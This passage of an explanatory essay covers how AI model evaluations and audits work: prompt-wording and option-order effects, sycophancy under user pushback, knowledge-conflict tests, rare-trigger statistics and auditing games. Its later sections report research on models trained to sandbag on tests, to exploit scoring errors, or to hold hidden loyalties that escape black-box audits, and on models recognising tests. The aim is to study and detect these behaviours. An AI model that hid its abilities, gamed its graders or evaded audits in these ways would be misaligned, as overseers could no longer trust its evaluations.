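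When Luo and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice questions with realistic writing tasks, the models could do more than choose between the sources. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task but correct the false claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models did. A test that records only which source a model followed would miss both responses.

The length test has the same difficulty, because some users want long answers. The tester can instruct the grader to give no credit for length unless the extra text is correct and relevant, and ask people to confirm that the padding adds no such content. A grader that preferred the padded answer would then be going against its instructions. The test set also needs pairs in which the longer answer includes a necessary step that the shorter one omits.

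### Wording, order, sampling and effort

The third premise is weaker for text. An image classifier usually gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, but a language model's answer can also depend on the phrasing of the question, the order of the options, the instructions, the amount of reasoning and chance.

When a prompt contradicts what a model has memorized, seemingly irrelevant changes to the prompt can greatly affect which one the model follows. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open-weight models with false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London." They then either asked for the capital or had the model complete a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of Poland is". In Qwen3-14B, switching between these two formats changed how often the model answered from memory by 95 percentage points. Inserting text about plant cells between the false statement and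 the question raised agreement with the statement from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model, but lowered it by 28 to 39 points in some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models. The researchers conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model.

Ordinary benchmarks are less sensitive to paraphrase. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed multiple-choice questions without changing the right answers. The worst paraphrase lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5. The worst typing or spacing error lowered it by 6.5 and 9.3 points, respectively. A single kind of change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases.

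They also divide the variation in a model's results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The second part comes from questions the model answers correctly in some versions but not in others. Suppose one model gets half of the questions right in every version and the rest wrong in every version, while another gets each question right in half of its versions. Both score 50%, but the within-question share is 0% for the first and 100% for the second. In the real results, this share reached about half. Each version ran only once, so the share may include random variation between runs.

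The effect of option order can be mistaken for a preference about the options' content. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) tests models that choose between options in a single step. One of them, Laya, gave option A a probability of 0.83 when A was "poor people" and 0.84 when A was "rich people". A tester who used only one order would have reported a bias about wealth. According to *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), order mostly decides among the few options that a model already ranks highest, and it changes the answer more often when the model is uncertain. *GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the same position up to 92% of the time. This position bias disappeared only when the researchers averaged over all 32 arrangements of the prompt.

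Even the same cue can give different results when it is worded differently. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven frontier models whether an action in a short story was wrong, then had the user push back, either by stating the opposite opinion or by questioning the answer without taking a side. The control was the same conversation without the user's pushback. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often four of the models changed their answer after pushback than in the control.

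| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

The models' rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. Different strengths of the same kind gave similar rankings, with correlations above 0.8. A single score for "follows the user" would therefore hide the stable pattern within each kind of pushback.

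The size of the measured effect also depends on which items are tested. The opposing opinion raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict by 17.5 percentage points on stories where it had always given the same verdict, and by 91.7 points on the ten stories where its verdicts were most divided. A test set drawn equally from the two groups would give an average increase of about 55 points, twice the published average for the same model.

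More reasoning makes answers more consistent, but not fully consistent. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answers 94.9% of questions correctly at low effort and 97.8% at the highest. On a stricter measure, which requires all four attempts to succeed across a family of related items, the share rises much more, from 74.3% to 92.4%. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 long chains of front-and-behind relations in two equivalent wordings. At high effort, its accuracy on the longest chains was 94% with the original wording but 65% with the other. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which repeats each test ten times, finds that larger models vary less between runs than smaller ones in the same family, though some variation remains.

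A tester should average over wording, option order and repeated samples, because these are accidents of the test. Suppose that *n* items appear in each of *w* wordings, with *k* samples of each combination. If the three sources of variation simply add up, the variance of the average result is

*τ*²/*w* + *σ*²/*n* + *ε*²/(*wnk*)

where *τ*, *σ* and *ε* are the standard deviations due to wording, items and sampling. With values of 10, 30 and 40 points, 1,000 items in one wording give a standard error of 10.1 points. Doubling the number of items barely changes this, but using ten wordings reduces it to 3.3.

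Instructions and reasoning effort are different, because whoever deploys the model chooses them. Averaging results from "use the document" and "use your own knowledge" would produce a number that describes no real system. The tester should report each setting separately, or test only the one in use.

Even an averaged result may not apply to another model. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained 75 small transformers to find the latest value assigned to an item in a list. In the training data, the latest value was also always the rarest. All 75 models were at least 99.9% accurate. They then edited the lists so that the latest value was no longer the rarest. In three models that differed only in their random seed, the edit shifted preferences toward the rarity rule on 10%, 48% and 98% of the lists. A conflict result may therefore not hold after retraining, even on the same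 kind of data.

Unstable answers can still come from a stable rule. If a model adds up evidence, a cue with a constant weight will decide close cases and have little effect on clear ones. The grader's padded pairs are close cases, because the padded answer and its original are equally good by design. A 58% preference for the padded answer corresponds to adding 0.32 to the log-odds in its favour. Suppose the shorter answer is clearly better, and the grader would choose it 88% of the time if length had no effect. The same weight lowers this to 84%, and would lower 98.2% to 97.5%. A preference that is easy to measure on padded pairs could therefore be almost undetectable on ordinary ones, as in Norman and colleagues' results.

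### Test recognition and published items

The fourth premise is also weaker for text because a language model, unlike an image classifier, may recognise a test and answer differently. Some items make it almost obvious that they are tests, such as Young's hint that an automatic grader expects a certain option.

If a model recognises an item as a test, the result could be biased in either direction. The model may check more carefully for a hidden constraint, which would conceal a shortcut it takes elsewhere. It may also apply constraints where there are none, which is one possible, untested explanation for the excess of careful answers on CORE-100. The answers alone can't show whether this happened, but the tester can mix the items with real requests and ask the model to pick out the tests. If it does no better than chance, recognition is a less likely explanation. Better performance would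 show that the model can recognise the tests, but not that this affects its normal answers.

Items can also be strange without looking like tests, and a model that rejects an absurd document may still accept a believable one. In one of Jeripity Venkata's documents, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE is the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Such implausible claims account for some of the cases in which Llama 4 Maverick rejected the document. Luo and colleagues likewise found that models resisted documents from FaithEval, an older test set with overtly false claims, more than documents from the other sets.

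The best defence against a model recognising the test is to use pairs in which each version looks ordinary by itself. For example, a résumé with a woman's name gives no hint of its counterpart with a man's name. Text has an advantage here over style transfer, whose images never look like ordinary photographs. If the model still recognises the test, and this raises or lowers acceptance equally for both versions, the difference between them stays the same. But if recognition makes the model ignore names, the test understates everyday bias.

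Published items create a further problem, because later models may train on them. The car-wash question had circulated for five months before Li and colleagues ran their main test. They acknowledge that this may have raised accuracy where the constraint applies, and add that paired scoring partly corrects for it. If memorisation adds *m* to the share of "drive" answers in both versions, selectivity stays the same:

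(*p*₁ + *m*) − (*p*₀ + *m*) = *p*₁ − *p*₀

The correction fails if the model has memorised the answer to the original question without also applying it to the gift card.

Li and colleagues stored a digital fingerprint of each batch of CORE-100 items before querying any model on it. The fingerprint shows that they didn't adjust the items to suit the results, but it can't keep the items out of future training data. New items from an old template may not help much either, since BERT reached 100% on HANS after training on similar examples. Luo and colleagues needed new false documents for their test, but they could safely reuse published questions because they needed facts that the models already knew.

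This premise is fairly safe for the grader. It normally compares answers written by other models, so most test items look like its usual input. But two versions of the same answer side by side are unusual, and might lead the grader to look for the difference. The tester can avoid this by having the grader compare each version separately with a third, unrelated answer.

### Artificial conflicts and real documents

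The fifth premise is easier to test for text than for image texture because researchers can compare artificial conflicts with real ones. Documents that contradict a model's memory are common, whereas style-transfer images have no everyday counterpart.

Kortukov and colleagues selected questions that models had answered incorrectly from memory, then gave the models real documents containing the right answer. The models kept their old answer in only 0.1 to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. In an earlier study with artificial documents, models kept their old answer in up to 20% of cases on one of these sets and 75% on another.

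The two studies also differ in their choice of questions. In the earlier one, the remembered answers were correct and the documents were false. Wrong answers may come from weaker memories, which are easier to override. Jeripity Venkata's results support this explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned its own answer for 95% of questions about obscure subjects, compared with 72% of those about well-known ones. Part of the drop may therefore come from the choice of questions.

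Kortukov and colleagues also found that keeping the old answer was a minor cause of error. On average, Llama 2 7B corrected its answer in 77.0% of cases, kept the old one in 1.6%, and changed to a different wrong answer in 21.3%. Keeping the old answer, which is the behaviour most conflict tests measure, therefore accounted for only about 7% of its errors. The real documents also revealed an error that the artificial ones had missed. A model was more likely to keep its wrong answer if that answer appeared somewhere in the document. The models were from 2023, and newer ones may read more accurately.

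Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared two artificial test sets with web pages retrieved for 1,329 claims that fact-checkers had examined. They asked two small models whether each claim was true, with and without the evidence, and measured how far the probabilities moved. If the probability of an answer changes from *p* to *q*, the change is

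(*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) for an increase, or (*q* − *p*)/*p* for a decrease

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5, because it is half of the possible increase. The full score averages these changes over "true", "false" and "none", counting changes toward the evidence as positive and changes away from it as negative.

In the artificial sets, evidence against a claim often had a negative score, meaning that the models moved away from what the evidence said. This rarely happened with real evidence. In one artificial set, models made more use of supporting evidence that repeated the words of the claim. Word overlap predicted this use much less well with the real pages, so a tester who had found the cue in artificial text would have overestimated its importance.

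The paper's description of memory conflicts as rare in real data is too strong. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of the real supporting evidence contradicted the model's original answer, compared with 97% in one artificial set. The 58% figure may not be typical, since people send doubtful claims to fact-checkers. More importantly, half of the retrieved pages didn't clearly settle the claim, whereas artificial documents almost always do.

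Artificial conflicts seem to exaggerate how much models rely on memory, because the documents are often unconvincing. Jeripity Venkata compares a study that replaced names in existing passages, where models ignored the document about 47% of the time, with one that used fluent invented passages, where they followed it about 96% of the time. A replaced name may clash with the rest of the passage. Unconvincing documents can also make models look harder to mislead than they are. Luo and colleagues' plausible documents misled models more often than those in the older test sets did.

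A conflict may also have little effect on an ordinary task. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) describes a test in which models turned tables of facts into prose. On a scale from 1 to 5, the main judge model rated texts based on false facts only 0.05 points lower than those based on true ones. Another judge model found an effect three to four times as large, but that is still at most 0.2 points.

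The most direct way to test the fifth premise for the grader is to edit ordinary pairs of answers. Suppose the tester collects 1,000 such pairs with reliable human verdicts and shortens the longer answer in each without losing substance. The tester then rewrites each shortened answer to restore its length, and uses this version as a control for the side effects of rewriting. If shortening changes 30 verdicts from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, length caused a net 20 errors, or 2% of all verdicts. This result is compatible with a 58% preference for padding in the conflict test.

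An error rate of 2% may be acceptable for ranking existing answers but not for training, where the rate could rise as the trained model learns to pad its answers. Reber and colleagues accept that a reward model's sensitivity to a cue doesn't show how a model trained on its scores will behave. The tester would have to repeat the measurement on the trained model's answers.

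## What outputs alone can and cannot show

A tester who suspects that a grader rewards length can measure the effect from the grader's outputs alone. An auditor of an unfamiliar system often has no such suspicion to start from. With only black-box access, the auditor has to work out which cues to test and can't look inside the model to see why a cue matters.

### Finding candidate cues

The simplest source of candidate cues is knowledge of the task. Van Dijk and de Croon, for example, worked out from camera geometry that a depth network could use size or vertical position.

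Researchers can also find cues to test by searching the data. Liu and colleagues found the protein identifiers by looking for text that predicted the right answer. A lookup table based on two digits of each identifier scored 0.70 at ranking binding pairs above non-binding ones, without using any biological information. Finding such a pattern requires access to the data or similar data, which an outsider may not have.

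A language model can also propose cues. Arcuschin and colleagues' automated search starts from the inputs, while Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, start from the tested model's responses. They collect 30 responses to each prompt, and a second model looks for unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

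One of the behaviours they found is a natural cue conflict. A short program defines a function called randomNum(max, min), but its arithmetic doesn't match the names. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, typically 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the model had been relying on the names rather than the arithmetic.

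An investigation like this costs about $1 to $2, but it can only begin if a response looks odd. A search that starts from the inputs is better suited to finding hidden influences, such as the effect of religion on Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions.

In November 2026, Liu and Yang measured how many flaws a language model can find through queries (*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*). They trained eight models to predict outcomes after a stroke and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. Some copies underestimated one group's risk by 1 unit of log-odds, which turns a risk of 50% into 27%. GPT-6 Astra could request predictions and run calculations, but it couldn't see the weights and wasn't told which models had flaws. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. In the other three, it missed the same flaw, the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

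It also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 that a program could check failed. Most of these were real features of the model that were too small to count as problems, but 15% of all the checked problems did not appear in the model. The prompt also named the three kinds of flaw, so the result may not extend to kinds that the prompt doesn't name. A script written for these three kinds found all 24 flaws. Language models therefore seem good at proposing cues, but each proposal needs its own controlled test.

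### Rare triggers

Suppose an auditor swaps the name on 300 independently chosen résumés and no decision changes. If the swap changes a share *p* of decisions, the chance of seeing no changes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 trials, the limit is about 1%. An employer with 100,000 applications could still have about 1,000 decisions that depend on the name. The trials also have to be independent. Running 30 résumés ten times each also gives 300 trials, but if the effect depends on the résumé, the limit is closer to 10%.

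Some cues matter only when a rare feature, or trigger, is present. If one input in a million contains the trigger, an auditor who samples ordinary inputs needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3 million

queries for a 95% chance of including it even once. With 10,000 queries, the chance is 1%. If the model misbehaves on only 70% of the inputs that contain the trigger, the number rises to 4.3 million, and the auditor still has to recognise the misbehaviour. A service with 10 million requests a day would meet the same trigger about ten times daily.

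Auditors who know where to look need far fewer queries. If the trigger occurs only in a category that makes up a thousandth of the inputs, it appears in one in a thousand inputs from that category, and 3,000 queries are enough. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that fixed black-box tests detected nothing in models that secretly favoured one politician until the auditors knew which politician it was. Even then, detection remained rare.

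Internal access can also speed up the search for failures. Casper and colleagues explain that an auditor with gradients can adjust an input step by step towards a failure instead of waiting to come across one. This works better for images than for text because words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can.

### Different reasons for the same answers

Suppose three vision-language models usually choose the lower object as the closer one. They score the same when height is a misleading cue, but for different reasons:

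| Hypothetical model | Accuracy when height misleads | Accuracy when heights are equal |
|---|---|---|
| A: has no depth information | 10% | 50% |
| B: has depth information, but height overrides it | 10% | 95% |
| C: has depth information that never affects its answers | 10% | 50% |

Outputs on images with equal heights are enough to distinguish B from A and C. But if A and C give the same answers to every possible input, no query can distinguish them. A tester would then have to inspect their internal values, as with the depth probe that was right while Qwen3-VL-8B answered wrongly, or change the models themselves.

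The difference affects how to repair the model. Model A has to learn to extract depth from images. Models B and C may only need to rely more on the information they already have, a change Zou and Marttinen achieved in some models with an internal edit. A developer who has only a list of failures can train the model on them, but Casper and colleagues warn that this may leave the underlying problem in place. For instance, after training on HANS-like examples, BERT seemed to have learned another shortcut.

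Outputs alone can also mislead forecasts of what a model will be able to do after further training. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to hide their abilities during tests (sandbagging). Further training on a single correct demonstration restored the models' full performance. One example could hardly have taught them the task, so they must already have been able to do it. Someone who had seen only their test answers would have badly underestimated what they could do after that small amount of training.

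A behavioural finding is enough for deciding whether to use a model as it is. An employer who learns that an applicant's name changes the model's interview decisions has good reason to stop using it, whatever the mechanism. Someone choosing between two depth networks for a particular camera mainly needs to know each network's errors with that camera.

### The argument for internal access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, partly because a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about untested inputs without further assumptions. They also argued that black-box access doesn't let an auditor test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, for example, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer who knows the test questions could also correct the answers to them without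 fixing the flaw.

They also recommend "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which could help auditors find cues to test. For example, an auditor might learn that all the hospital's scans of sick patients came from one machine.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits more strongly. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that such access works for any kind of model and measures how the system actually behaves. The claim about behavior holds for the inputs the auditor tries, provided that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be the minimum for an audit and still be insufficient to answer some questions.

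Casper and colleagues base their case mainly on a review of earlier research, not on a direct comparison of audits with and without internal access. Later experiments provide some of that comparison.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a hidden flaw and other groups try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025, using a model trained to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting errors in how its answers were scored. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams discovered the objective. Lamerton and Roger add that the teams had different levels of access and that asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features that people can label, could help recover it. But one model and four teams are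 too few to measure how much each kind of access contributes.

That game also had no harmless models, so it couldn't test for false alarms. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, included three harmless models alongside two that were sandbagging, and asked a team of three or four people to tell them apart. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three harmless ones. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They classified two correctly, still fewer than expected from guessing.

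The team relied heavily on outputs in the first phase, and harmless models with odd habits looked suspicious. The probes gave better evidence about one of the sandbagging models, but the odd habits also triggered them. The game is good evidence that black-box methods can fail against people who deliberately hide a flaw, but it doesn't show that internal access solves the problem.

Black-box audits have done better on other planted behaviours. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an automated agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with the models.

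### Comparisons of auditing tools

AuditBench replaces human teams with an automated auditor, so researchers can repeat the same audit with different tools. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or making up citations. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model and then makes ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat, the auditor identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs.

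The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. They used another model to write many varied prompts, which raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. But they required more control than a chat window offers, such as the ability to write the first words of the model's reply or remove the chat format.

Five tools that read or changed activations raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 points on the models with the strongest training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor often failed to use good evidence or followed a false lead, so a more capable auditor might benefit more from the same tools.

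In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used simpler behaviours whose causes they knew exactly. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Each model's rule used one to four of the fields. An automated auditor saw a model's decisions on ten random inputs and had to predict the model's decisions on others. Some models also learned to explain their decisions, either truthfully or by citing the wrong fields. The table shows how often the auditor's predictions were correct.

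| Models' explanations | Decisions only | With the model's explanation | With relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| None trained | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| Misleading | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each field contributed to a decision. It helped in all three groups, although a truthful explanation helped at least as much. Tools that didn't use gradients in this way gave no reliable improvement. The design also limits the black-box auditor by not letting them choose the inputs. A cue-conflict experiment changes one field at a time, which would normally reveal more about the rule than ten random inputs.

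Planted behaviours may also make internal tools look more useful than they are. Karvonen and colleagues tested three activation-reading tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. The auditor saw a conversation and had to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour, and none of the tools improved its predictions. Training a model to have a hidden quirk often leaves a noticeable trace in its activations of something that isn't in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already, and the tools rarely connected it to the response.

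This experiment covers only cases where the auditor could have made the edit and observed the result. Tools that examine a model's internals may be more useful where no clean edit exists, for example to find out whether the model represented its input as a possible test without mentioning this in its output.

For small prediction models, internal access has added little so far. When Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two stroke networks, its approximations explained 95.1% of the variation in the networks' outputs, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. Their earlier *Computation, not weight access* (2026) found the same for simulated networks with up to 38,401 weights. These networks are tiny compared with language models, and an auditor can query them thousands of times in one calculation.

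A tool's value can even depend on which flaw the auditor is looking for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in medical language models and found that all three internal tools helped identify racial bias, but that one made age bias harder to identify.

### Internal evidence can mislead too

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. If a classifier can't detect the user's politics in the model's activations, this is better evidence against such adaptation than a set of unbiased answers, though a more powerful classifier might still detect them. If the classifier does detect them, the model may represent the user's politics without using them in its answers. The auditor would then need to change the stated politics and compare the answers.

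An auditor who relied on the depth probe would likewise have expected Qwen3-VL-8B to answer correctly.

Zhong and colleagues measured this problem in the car-purchase task by checking whether several tools' scores depended on a field's role in the decision or merely on which field it was. For the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, the field's identity explained 47% of the variance in the scores, and its role in the rule added only 2%. For relevance patching, identity explained 3% and role added 56%. A score from inside the network can therefore reflect the input well but contain almost no information about the decision.

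Internal tools and conflict tests are more useful together. A probe can suggest that a model has information it isn't using, and researchers can then change the input or the network to test whether that information affects the answer.

### What a black-box audit report should state

Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's methods and access to the model. Readers of a cue-conflict audit also need to know exactly what the auditor changed and what else could explain the result. The entries below continue the invented example of a model that screens 2,000 résumés, and the control results are also invented.

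| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System and access | Model version, date, full prompt and settings; outputs only |
| Cue | First name, changed from a man's to a woman's |
| Control items | The same résumés with one woman's name changed to another's |
| Effect size | 3.0 points more acceptances with the woman's name (130 changes one way, 70 the other) |
| 95% interval | 1.6 to 4.4 points |
| Control result | 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 1.7 (98 changes one way, 92 the other) |
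| Other cues tested | All of them, including those with no detectable effect |
| Untested cues | Age, disability, combinations of traits, rare phrases |

With *b* and *c* as in McNemar's test and *n* pairs in total, the effect is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

This gives a standard error of 0.70 points for the name swap, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. In the control, changing one woman's name to another's altered 190 decisions, almost as many as the 200 in the main test, so most of the individual changes are probably random. Only the imbalance between the two directions is evidence of a preference for women, so the report needs the numbers for both.

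A second control should change something that ought to matter, such as a required qualification. If a cue changed no decisions in *n* trials, the report should give an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the rate of changed decisions, rather than state that the cue has no effect.

An audit report should say how the auditor chose the cues and which kinds of input the sample covered. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether "We found no bias" means the auditor tested fifty cues or only one. An employer who reads that the auditor didn't test age can ask for that test before using the model.
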